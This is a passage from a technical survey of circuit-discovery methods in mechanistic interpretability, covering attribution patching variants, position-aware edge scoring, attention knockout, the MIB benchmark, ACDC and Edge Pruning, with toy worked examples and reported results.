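Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives of this kind among queries and keys in Pythia-12B. Their improved method, AtP\*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. If $\alpha$ is the vector of a head's attention weights at one position and $\tilde{\alpha}$ the same vector computed with the counterfactual query, the score of the query is

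$$(\tilde{\alpha} - \alpha) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial \alpha}$$

AtP\* corrects keys in a similar way. Correcting all the queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes. However, AtP\* scores nodes, including queries, keys and single neurons, rather than edges. Applying the same correction to edges would require calculating new attention weights for each of the 20,880 edges into queries and keys in GPT-2 small.

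AtP\* also deals with cancellation. Suppose a head in a 12-layer model raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through one later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a ninth, the estimate of the total is exactly zero. To correct this, AtP\* uses GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer with the gradient through that layer blocked. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Blocking the later layer in this example leaves the direct effect of 1.0, so the final score is $1.0 / 11 \approx 0.09$, which is close to the true effect only by coincidence. Among the most serious false negatives that GradDrop corrected in MLPs, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation.

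Kramár and colleagues use the scores only to decide what to test first. They patch the nodes exactly, in descending order of estimated effect, which removes the false positives. They then patch random groups of the remaining nodes to look for important ones that the estimate missed. This can bound the size of any missed effect with some probability, but it can't rule out that the estimate missed something.

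### Changing the backward pass

One can also change the rules by which the backward pass calculates gradients, instead of taking gradients at more points. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's predictions. The backward pass treats the attention weights and the scale in layer normalisation as constants, and treats an activation function as multiplication by a fixed factor. The forward pass doesn't change, and the method takes the same amount of compute as ordinary attribution patching.

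In the toy network, $f_1$ multiplies its input by itself, so such a rule fixes one of the two factors at 3 and gives a slope of 3 instead of 6. The scores of the two edges into $f_1$ become −6 and −3. This takes only one backward pass, whereas EAP-IG needs many steps to reach the same values. Many recent models have gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the same input. Arora and colleagues halve the gradient there for the same reason, since every route through such an MLP would otherwise count twice.

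Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with exact node patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the exact effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. Holding the attention weights constant makes the gradient at every query and key zero, so the scores miss connections through queries and keys, as do attribution graphs with fixed attention patterns.

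### The first comparisons

Syed and colleagues tested how well EAP recovers circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand for IOI, Greater-Than and the docstring task. They compared it with ACDC's exact edge-by-edge search. EAP did better on two of the three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third.

This was surprising because the scores were poor estimates. On the docstring task, attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, which were on average about half as large as the scores. Syed and colleagues traced the largest errors to edges whose effect levels off as the patch approaches the counterfactual value, as it does in the toy network. EAP can still separate important edges from the rest when it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. On IOI, only six edges outside the published circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. Syed and colleagues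 recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on those that remain, which improved the result on the docstring task.

Agreement with a published circuit is an uncertain standard because the published circuit may be incomplete, as the IOI circuit was. In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov instead measured faithfulness by running each circuit with all other edges switched off. They tested circuits built from EAP scores, EAP-IG scores and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small.

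- On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, nothing remained after the researchers removed disconnected parts. EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which the other methods ranked highly.
- On naming the country of a capital city, EAP-IG recovered at least 20 percentage points more of the model's performance than EAP at every circuit size. On Greater-Than, the difference was about 10 points for small circuits.
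- On IOI, circuits from exact patching quickly passed 80%, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% when the metric was the logit difference.
- On naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with KL divergence recovered the full score with 2,000 edges. EAP recovered about half, and exact patching also fell short of the full score.

The last result may make EAP-IG look better than it is. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov warn that its circuit could score well partly because it omits heads that push the model away from the right answer.

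EAP-IG's scores correlated with the exact effects at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors weren't consistently smaller, and its ranking of all 32,491 edges was further from the exact ranking than EAP's was. Its advantage was among the top 50 or so edges, where a small circuit gets most of its edges.

### The 2025 benchmark

These early results are now mostly of historical interest, because they come from small models and each study used its own measure. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) set up the public benchmark on which Brunello and colleagues later tested their path search. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B on IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It includes only the pairs of model and task where the model does reasonably well.

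Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking, from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them. The faithfulness $f(k)$ of the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges is 0 if it does no better than a model with every edge off, and 1 if its logit difference equals the full model's. The benchmark then calculates two areas:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(k)\rvert \, dk \qquad \text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk$$

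CMD measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. CPR is higher for circuits that do better on the task, and can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer.

The table gives averages of the published scores over 11 combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one task.

| Method | Average CMD (lower is better) | Average CPR (higher is better) |
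|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.72 | |
| EAP, replacing values with means | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| Node scores with integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs does best overall. It has a clear lead on CPR. On CMD, where lower is better, it is barely ahead of plain EAP, and most of the difference comes from IOI in Qwen-2.5, where EAP scores 0.15 and EAP-IG 0.02. EAP does better on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, scoring 0.09 to EAP-IG's 0.14. Scoring whole nodes does much worse on CMD, because including a node means including all its outgoing edges.

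A low CMD score is weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits, because circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for nine tenths of the area. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 1% of the edges and everything with 2% would still score about 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, which is more than in the Greater-Than circuit that Conmy and colleagues drew. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are therefore a poor guide to how well methods find the small circuits researchers usually want to study.

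Exact edge patching did far worse than the gradient methods in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran it on too few examples, since it is so slow, and because it measures each edge's effect as if all the others stayed on.

The benchmark also includes a small model trained to carry out a known IOI circuit, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right edges. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the right edges from the wrong ones, EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81, plain EAP 0.73 and EAP-IG with blended inputs 0.71. Random scores gave 0.44 and exact patching 0.28. The method that leads overall is not the best at finding the right edges in the one case where researchers know them, though a model trained to contain a given circuit may differ from an ordinary one.

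### Newer methods

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams submitted circuit methods. The team with the highest CPR scores averaged the three variants of EAP with Edge Pruning, and used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for the Edge Pruning mask.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
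|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The team entered only these three combinations, so it is unclear whether the lead holds in larger models. Another team kept EAP-IG but discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data, and also changed how it chose edges from the ranking. Its CMD scores were 0.01 to 0.08 in eight of the nine combinations it entered. In the ninth, multiple choice in Llama-3.1, it scored 0.45, far worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

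Arora and colleagues adapted relevance patching to edges and tested several variants on Llama-3.1. They call it the best method on the benchmark, but their best variant had an average CMD of 0.08, the same as plain EAP, and EAP-IG had 0.10. The evidence for relevance patching is stronger for single neurons. On subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1 8B, they used relevance scores to find circuits of about 200 MLP neurons with almost perfect faithfulness. The scores did better than integrated gradients, which needed ten backward passes instead of one.

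EAP-GP changes the path between the two inputs to avoid flat regions, and takes about twice as much compute as EAP-IG. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), it did worse than EAP-IG on IOI and Greater-Than. On IOI, its area under the faithfulness curve was −0.97, compared with 0.87 for EAP-IG. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns its scores by training. Its rankings differ from those of earlier methods mainly for MLPs, where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found ordinary gradients least reliable.

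EAP-IG with blended inputs still has the best record across models for general use, and *CircuitKIT* recommends EAP-IG as the default. The average of four methods leads on CPR in the settings its team has tested, but it requires training a mask. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, all the EAP variants need a counterfactual prompt that lines up with the original. This limits them to tasks for which someone can write such pairs.

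Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used EAP-IG with KL divergence on Qwen and Llama models to find attention heads that become active after the models are trained to reason at length. Switching off these heads in a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching off the heads found with EAP-IG raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

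## Edges between token positions

Basic EAP sums an edge's scores over all token positions, so a high score doesn't show where in the prompt the edge matters. Giving every component a separate node at each position solves this only if the graph also has edges between positions. Only attention heads can provide these edges, since no other component moves information between positions. Without them, the graph of a 16-token prompt would be 16 disconnected columns, and only the last would lead to the prediction.

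The missing connections are the edges inside attention heads that cross from one token position to another. In the IOI circuit, the Previous Token heads carry information from the first "John" to "went", the induction heads carry it from "went" to the second "John", and the S-Inhibition heads carry it from the second "John" to the final "to". The Name Mover heads carry information from "Mary" to the final "to".

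### Switches inside a head

A head's output at one position depends on the query at that position and on the keys and values at the positions it reads from. Suppose a head at the last token attends to three tokens with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values are the single numbers 4, 1 and 0. Its output is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 2.7$.

| Change | Attention weights | Output |
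|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 2.70 |
| First value set to 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Attention to the first token blocked | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 |
| First key changed to score like the second | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 | 2.14 |
| Query changed so that all three tokens score alike | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 |

By replacing the first token's value, we test whether the content the head copies from that token matters, given that the head still attends to it. The attention weights stay the same, so the output loses the 2.4 that the first token supplied.

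Replacing the key tests whether the first token's attention score matters. The first two tokens now have equal scores, so the attention weights are in the ratio 3 : 3 : 1 and the output is $(3 \times 4 + 3 \times 1)/7$, or about 2.14. The effect is small because the head still puts 43% of its attention on the first token and copies a 4 from it.

Replacing the query tests whether it matters what the last token is searching for. This can change all three scores at once.

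Blocking tests whether attention from the last token to the first is necessary. The softmax increases the other two weights so that they sum to one, and the output is 0.75. If the researcher instead set the first weight to zero after the softmax and left the others unchanged, the output would be 0.3, the same as with the value removed.

These tests can disagree. If all three values were 4, the output would be 4 wherever the head attended, so changing the key, changing the query or blocking the first token would have no effect. Setting the first value to 0 would still lower the output to 1.6.

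A crossing edge also specifies which position reads the information. Normally, every later token reads the same key and value from the first "John", so patching either one changes what all of them receive. Switching off the crossing edge from the first "John" to "went" still lets the second "John" read the original key and value.

### Blocking attention to follow a fact

Blocking requires no counterfactual prompt, which makes it easy to apply to ordinary factual statements. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, named the method attention knockout. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$ in some layer, they set the mask that a head adds to its attention scores to

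$$M_{r,c} = -\infty$$

for every head in that layer. The softmax turns this into a weight of zero and shares the freed attention among the other positions.

They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation. For both GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), they collected about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. They then blocked attention from the last position to either the subject tokens or the other tokens, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

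Blocking a connection in a single layer isn't enough, because the same information may have crossed in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues call this leakage. To reduce it, they blocked connections across a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model. Information can still cross outside the window, so a small drop doesn't show that a connection is unimportant.

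Blocking the last position's attention to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and the subject later. The order was the same in sentences that put the relation before the subject. Knockout identifies the layers in which information moves, so it complements restoring activations after adding noise, which identifies where in the model the information is located.

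Geva and colleagues then multiplied the attention layers' outputs at the last position by the unembedding matrix to see what those layers write there. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer had the final answer as its top token in 68.2% of prompts. The share fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to the other tokens. It was 44.4% when the last position could read only itself and the last token of the subject. Much of the necessary information is therefore at those two positions.

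The subject's vector contains many words related to the subject, and the attention heads promote the one that fits the relation, even when others are stronger in the vector. When attention layers produced the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. This ranking comes from multiplying the vector by the unembedding, which gives only an approximate reading of what an intermediate vector contains, especially in early layers.

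Most of those related words come from the early MLPs. Among the 50 top-ranked words at the last subject token, the share related to the subject rises to nearly half in the upper layers. Zeroing the outputs of early MLPs at that token, ten layers at a time, reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. In Qwen-based models, however, the early attention layers contribute more at the last subject token than the MLPs do, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025).

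Knockout reliably shows the general route that information takes between tokens. Because it blocks all heads in a layer at once, it can't show which head carried the fact. It also removes a token's content and its competition for attention together, so it can't show whether a key or a value was responsible.

### One decision for every position

Automatic searches usually keep or drop an edge at all token positions at once. Makou and colleagues still did so in 2026, and they left open whether their circuits specialise at particular tokens.

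Adding up an edge's effects over token positions can make a strong edge look weak, because positive and negative effects cancel, or overrate an edge with many small effects. For example, an edge that raises the score by 0.25 at each of 16 tokens ranks above one that raises it by 3 at a single token.

Haklay and colleagues found that both problems affect the ranking of GPT-2 small's edges on IOI well beyond the top 1%. The controls measure how much a ranking changes when only the prompt sample differs.

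| Part of the ranking | Edges changed by cancellation | Control | Edges changed by overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The rankings with and without cancellation disagree most about the top-ranked edges, which are the ones that make up a small circuit. Within the top 1%, their correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.985 for the control.

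If an edge helps at one token and does equal harm at another, switching it off at both may well leave the output unchanged. The estimated total of zero can then be correct, even though the edge has an effect at each token. A search that makes one decision about the edge for all positions can't keep the helpful effect without the harmful one.

### How PEAP scores a crossing edge

Haklay and colleagues call their method position-aware edge attribution patching, or PEAP. For an edge within one position, it uses the EAP formula but keeps a separate score for each token. That formula doesn't cover crossing edges because it requires the receiver's input to be a sum of the senders' outputs at the same position, whereas a head combines information from other positions through a softmax.

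PEAP therefore calculates exactly what the head would put out after the switch and uses a gradient only for the effect of that change on the rest of the model. If $h_i$ is the head's normal output at position $i$ and $h_i^*$ its output after the switch, the score is

$$\text{score} = (h_i^* - h_i) \cdot \nabla_{h_i} M$$

where $M$ is the metric. To switch the value at an earlier position $j$, the method keeps the attention weights and exchanges one term of the sum:

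$$h_i^* = h_i + a_{i,j}\,(v'_j - v_j)\,W_O$$

To switch the key or the query, it replaces the score between $i$ and $j$ and recomputes the softmax over all positions:

$$\tilde{s}_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k'_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} \;\;\text{(key)} \qquad\qquad \tilde{s}_{i,j} = \frac{q'_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} \;\;\text{(query)}$$

$$h_i^* = \sum_{m \le i} \tilde{a}_{i,m}\, v_m W_O, \qquad \tilde{a}_i = \operatorname{softmax}(s_{i,1}, \dots, \tilde{s}_{i,j}, \dots, s_{i,i})$$

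In the three-token example, suppose the metric rises by 2 for each unit of the head's output. Setting the first value to 0 then gives a score of $(0.3 - 2.7) \times 2 = -4.8$, and changing the first key gives $(2.14 - 2.7) \times 2$, or about −1.1.

PEAP recomputes the softmax to score crossing edges, so these scores capture large changes in attention that a gradient would miss where the softmax is flat. Scores for edges from earlier components into queries and keys can still miss such changes, because they come from the ordinary EAP formula.

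A head has only one query at each position, but the formula for a query edge uses the counterfactual query for token $j$ and the original query for all the others. This shows at which earlier token a change in the query matters, although it tests a state the head can't normally be in. For example, if the counterfactual query raised every attention score by the same amount, using it for all tokens wouldn't change the attention pattern. Patching a single query edge would still change the pattern, so that edge could get a large score.

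### Matching prompts of different lengths

Averaging position-specific scores over many prompts requires a rule for matching positions across prompts. Greater-Than prompts all come from one template and have the same number of tokens, so the fifth token always has the same role. For IOI, Wang and colleagues aligned only a few important words, such as the two mentions of the subject and the last word. Most text has neither a fixed template nor key words that can be matched across prompts. For example, an event may be "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in the next, which shifts every later token.

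Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, an ordered list of spans that together cover the whole prompt. Each span is a run of tokens with one role. A schema for IOI can divide "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into nine spans:

- the opening word, "When"
- the indirect object, "Mary"
- "and"
- the first mention of the subject, "John"
- the next word, "went"
- the rest of the first action, "to the store,"
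- the second mention of the subject, "John"
- the second action, "gave a drink"
- the last word, "to"

The method then builds a graph with one position for each span. It scores the edges between real tokens, adds up the scores of all token edges that belong to the same span edge, and averages over the prompts:

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $g_x$ gives the score of a token edge in prompt $x$, and $f_x(e)$ is the set of token edges that correspond to the span edge $e$. To test the resulting circuit on a prompt, the researcher converts each span edge back into its token edges and switches off the rest.

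The inner sum keeps the signs of the effects, so they can still cancel within a span. Each token with a special role therefore needs its own span, and the researcher has to know which tokens these are.

Haklay and colleagues automated this with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It wrote three schemas, each from a different group of five prompts, and combined them into one. If it could not apply the combined schema to at least 80% of those prompts, it started again. It then used the schema to divide every prompt in the dataset into spans, and a program checked that all spans were present in the right order and that each token belonged to exactly one.

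A schema based on the text alone may not match how the model under study processes it. In a second version, the researchers therefore marked the tokens that most affected the model's answer. They multiplied each token's embedding elementwise by the gradient of the metric and used the length of the resulting vector as the token's importance. They then applied a softmax to these values over the prompt's $n$ tokens, marked each token with a share above $1/n$, and told Claude to give such tokens their own spans if they mattered in many prompts. On Greater-Than, Claude put all four digits of the start year in one span without the marks, but separated the century from the last two digits when it had them, as a human-designed schema did.

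The procedure is not yet dependable. Haklay and colleagues required valid divisions for at least 90% of a dataset, and Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't meet their standards. Claude reached 90% in 28 of the 42 published runs, with validity as low as 48% in the failed runs, though every combination of task, model and method succeeded at least once in three attempts. A valid division can also be wrong. In the selected runs, 81.5% to 100% of the spans matched those a person marked using the same schema.

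### Smaller circuits on three tasks

Haklay and colleagues tested PEAP on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and on gender bias in Llama-3-8B. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 others to test it. Their main measure was how often the circuit's top token matched the full model's.

On all three tasks, position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. On Greater-Than, they needed several orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Some advantage is expected, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each edge at every token. This also makes such circuits poor descriptions of the mechanism. If a head matters at only one token out of 16, most of its edges in the circuit have no role in the task.

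Schemas from Claude with marked tokens produced circuits about as faithful as those from human-designed schemas. Claude's schemas did slightly better for IOI in Llama-3-8B, perhaps because the human schema came from research on GPT-2 small. But the differences between schemas in Llama were small, and all the schemas did better than ignoring position.

The bias task uses Winobias, a set of sentences about people in stereotyped professions. In one prompt, a doctor offers a nurse some apples "because she had too many of them", and the model must complete a sentence saying who "she" is. The right answer is "doctor", but Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer on 64.8% of such prompts and the right one on 34.5%. Haklay and colleagues kept the prompts that the model answered with the stereotype, so a faithful circuit should make the same mistake.

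Small circuits often gave the right answer instead. As the researchers added edges, the stereotyped answer returned, and this reversal was especially strong when they distinguished between token positions. They suggest that some components support both answers, but they didn't examine which ones. The small circuits leave out the source of the bias, so they are less useful here than larger circuits that fail the task.

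### When the order changes

A schema requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt. Attention only runs forwards, so the graph can have an edge from "Mary" to "John" or from "John" to "Mary", but not both. Haklay and colleagues therefore had to split IOI into two datasets, one with the indirect object first and one with the subject first. Putting both names in one span would have kept the prompts together, but it would have mixed signals that the model has to tell apart. They also split the Winobias prompts by whether the first or second person was the right answer.

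There is evidence that GPT-2 small processes the two orders differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt with ACC++, which builds on Franco and Crovella's decomposition of attention scores. The GPT-2 circuits depended strongly on which name came first, while those in Pythia-160M depended more on small changes in wording. Even if a schema allowed averaging over both orders, the average could therefore have combined two mechanisms.

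ACC++ doesn't need to align prompts because it explains one attention decision at a time. For a head that attends from one token to another, it lists what each earlier component wrote at the two tokens along the directions that the head compares. These signals affect the query at the attending token and the key at the attended token. The method removes the strongest signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It recomputes the softmax each time, so a signal counts only if it favours the attended token over the others. In GPT-2 small, the resulting IOI circuits had 154 edges on average, compared with 639 for the previous version of the method.

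This makes ACC++ a useful complement to PEAP, but its edges explain only where heads attend. Tracing what a head copies from the other token would also require edges into values.

### Long prompts and chains of thought

Language models now often write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied chains of thought from a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. These averaged 4,208 tokens, or 8.9 million pairs of positions. With 48 layers of 40 heads and three crossing edges per head and pair, the graph would have about 51 billion crossing edges. There is also no obvious counterfactual, since a second chain of thought would rarely match the first word for word.

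Bogdan and colleagues used sentences as the units instead. The average text had 144 sentences, or about 10,000 pairs. For each sentence, they stopped all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head, and measured how much the predictions in each later sentence changed. This is attention knockout with a window that covers the whole model, so later tokens can't get information from the blocked sentence through other layers. But the later text stays the same. If a calculation produces 20 and the next sentence repeats the number, the model can still use the repeated number, so the test measures only how much later predictions depend on attention to the original sentence.

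They worried that blocking so much attention might push the model into unusual states. As a check, they removed a sentence, let the model continue 100 times without it, and recorded which later sentences still appeared. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of 20 texts, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because a fresh continuation includes indirect effects and random variation, but the correlation is too weak to justify relying on any single connection in the map.

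*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which removes a sentence from the text itself and measures the change in the log probability of every later sentence. It needs one forward pass for each sentence removed and no access to the model's internals. On school mathematics problems, it scored up to 15% to 30% higher than the attention-blocking method on a test of how well importance scores predict the model's behaviour. This result favours deleting text for finding out which sentences matter. However, deletion can't show how the information travels, and the paper doesn't examine the internal mechanism.

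Bogdan and colleagues found heads, mostly in later layers, that concentrate attention on a few earlier sentences, often ones that state a plan or reconsider a previous step. Switching these heads off reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads. This is causal evidence that the heads matter as a group, but the links between individual heads and sentences are inferred from attention weights alone.

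*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies the residual stream at a single token of a chain of thought into a second run, in which the model has to answer directly. Patching into the last position of the second run had the strongest effect. Such a patch creates a connection that neither run contains, so it can show that a token's state holds information useful for the answer, but not that any head normally carries that information to the last position.

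Doing this for every token is slow. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports about 30 seconds per token position on one graphics processor, so a text of 4,208 tokens would take about 35 hours. To limit the computation, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patches only three late layers in each of its two models.

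## Choosing which edges to keep, and testing the resulting circuit

Patching and gradients give an effect for each edge, but that effect depends on which other edges are on. A researcher therefore has to choose a set of edges as the circuit, then run it with all other edges switched off to test whether it still does the task. The researcher can choose the set by removing edges from the full model one at a time, adding them one at a time to an empty circuit, or training a mask over all edges together.

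### Removing edges from the full model

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduces ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which automates the kind of search that Wang and colleagues did by hand for IOI. The researcher chooses a set of prompts with matching counterfactuals, a graph of the model and a threshold $\tau$. The search then runs as follows.

1. Start with every edge on, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
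2. At the current node, switch off one incoming edge by giving it the counterfactual value.
3. Measure how far the predictions are from the full model's. If the KL divergence has grown by less than $\tau$, leave the edge off for good. Otherwise switch it back on.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

If $G$ is the full model and $H$ the graph that remains so far, the search drops an edge $e$ when

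$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H \setminus e\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H\big) < \tau$$

The search tests each edge with all previously removed edges still off. Once all of a node's outgoing edges are off, its incoming edges can no longer affect the output, so the search removes them too.

The two-component toy network illustrates the procedure. It computes $f_1(A) + A$, with $f_0(x) = 2x$, $A = f_0(x) + x$ and $f_1(a) = a^2$. The original output is 12 and every counterfactual value is 0. The table uses the distance from 12 instead of KL divergence, with a threshold of 2.5.

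| Edge tested | Output with the edge off | Added distance from 12 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 \to$ output | 3 | 9 | Keep |
| $f_0 \to$ output | 10 | 2 | Drop |
| $x \to$ output | 9 | 1 | Drop |
| $f_0 \to f_1$ | 1 | 8 | Keep |
| $x \to f_1$ | 4 | 5 | Keep |
| $x \to f_0$ | 1 | 8 | Keep |

The circuit keeps four of the six edges and outputs 9, which differs from the full network's output by 3. This is more than the threshold, which limits the effect of each removal but not their sum. In GPT-2 small, thousands of removals that each have a very small effect can add up in the same way.

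The order of the tests can also affect the result. If a component needs only one of two inputs, the search drops whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues tested later senders before earlier ones and found one case where the order changed their results.

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in it. But that circuit has 262 edges when drawn in the same way, so ACDC left out most of it. The overlap alone can't show whether the omitted edges were unnecessary or the threshold was too high.

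Conmy and colleagues also compared ACDC with two methods that select components instead of edges. ACDC agreed best with the published circuits on IOI, Greater-Than and one of two transformers compiled from programs. They found all the methods very sensitive to the choice of counterfactual. On both compiled models, ACDC did poorly when they patched with counterfactual values but recovered the known circuits perfectly, at any threshold above zero, when they patched with zeros.

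The search needs one forward pass per edge for each batch of prompts, and researchers usually repeat it to find a good threshold. Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from Pythia models. A single run took from 80 seconds on the 70-million-parameter model to 3.5 hours on the one-billion-parameter model. The whole project used about 736 GPU-hours, including 289 to choose thresholds. In Pythia-1.4B, the chosen threshold gave a circuit of 2,097 edges, while the next lower threshold gave 3,770 and the next higher gave 1,197. The size of an ACDC circuit therefore depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

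### Building up from the logits

Gradient methods score all edges at once, so keeping the highest-scoring edges takes the least computation of any way to get a circuit. But those edges may not form a path from the input to the output. In the toy network, the two edges with the largest individual effects are $x \to f_0$ (−10) and $f_1 \to$ output (−9). They don't share a node, so a circuit with only these two edges passes no information from the input to the output.

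Greedy construction, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used for their EAP-IG circuits, avoids some of this by growing the circuit backwards.

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits.
2. Look at all edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, and add the one with the largest absolute score, along with its sender.
3. Repeat until the circuit has the desired number of edges.
4. Remove any component that has no connection back to the input.

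With the exact single-edge effects as scores, the procedure adds $f_1 \to$ output, $f_0 \to f_1$, $x \to f_0$ and $x \to f_1$ in that order, which are the same four edges that ACDC kept. The scores stay fixed throughout, so unlike ACDC the procedure doesn't take into account which edges are already on or off. One badly scored edge can also cut off everything upstream of it, as happened in plain EAP's small circuits for subject-verb agreement.

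Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC on their copying task, in which the model continues a repeated sequence. For EAP-IG, they kept the highest-scoring edges instead of building the circuit greedily from the logits. In the four larger Pythia models, ACDC's circuits gave the right answer on 88% to 96% of prompts, while EAP-IG's circuits with the same number of edges did so on 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to reach half of the model's own accuracy. Disconnected edges probably explain part of the gap, and greedy construction might have narrowed it.

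The gradient methods did better than exact edge patching in the 2025 benchmark, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the result above, because ACDC tests each edge in the network left after earlier removals, not in the intact model. The circuits here also had only 3% to 12% of the edges in the four larger models, while the benchmark gives most weight to larger circuits.

### Training a mask over all edges

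Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, treats the choice as a training problem. Each edge has a mask value $z$ between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and the model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the masks, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{circuit}) + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

where $s$ is the share of edges that are off and $t$ a target that rises from zero during training. The training procedure also adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in the opposite direction, to maximise the loss, which increases the pressure while the circuit has too many edges on.

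A mask that ended at 0.4 would describe a connection that is neither on nor off. To prevent this, the method draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each edge, from a distribution that training can shift up or down, and sets

$$z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,r - 0.1)\big)$$

The mask is exactly 0 when $r$ is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when $r$ is above 11/12. After training, a cutoff such as 0.5 converts any mask values in between to 0 or 1.

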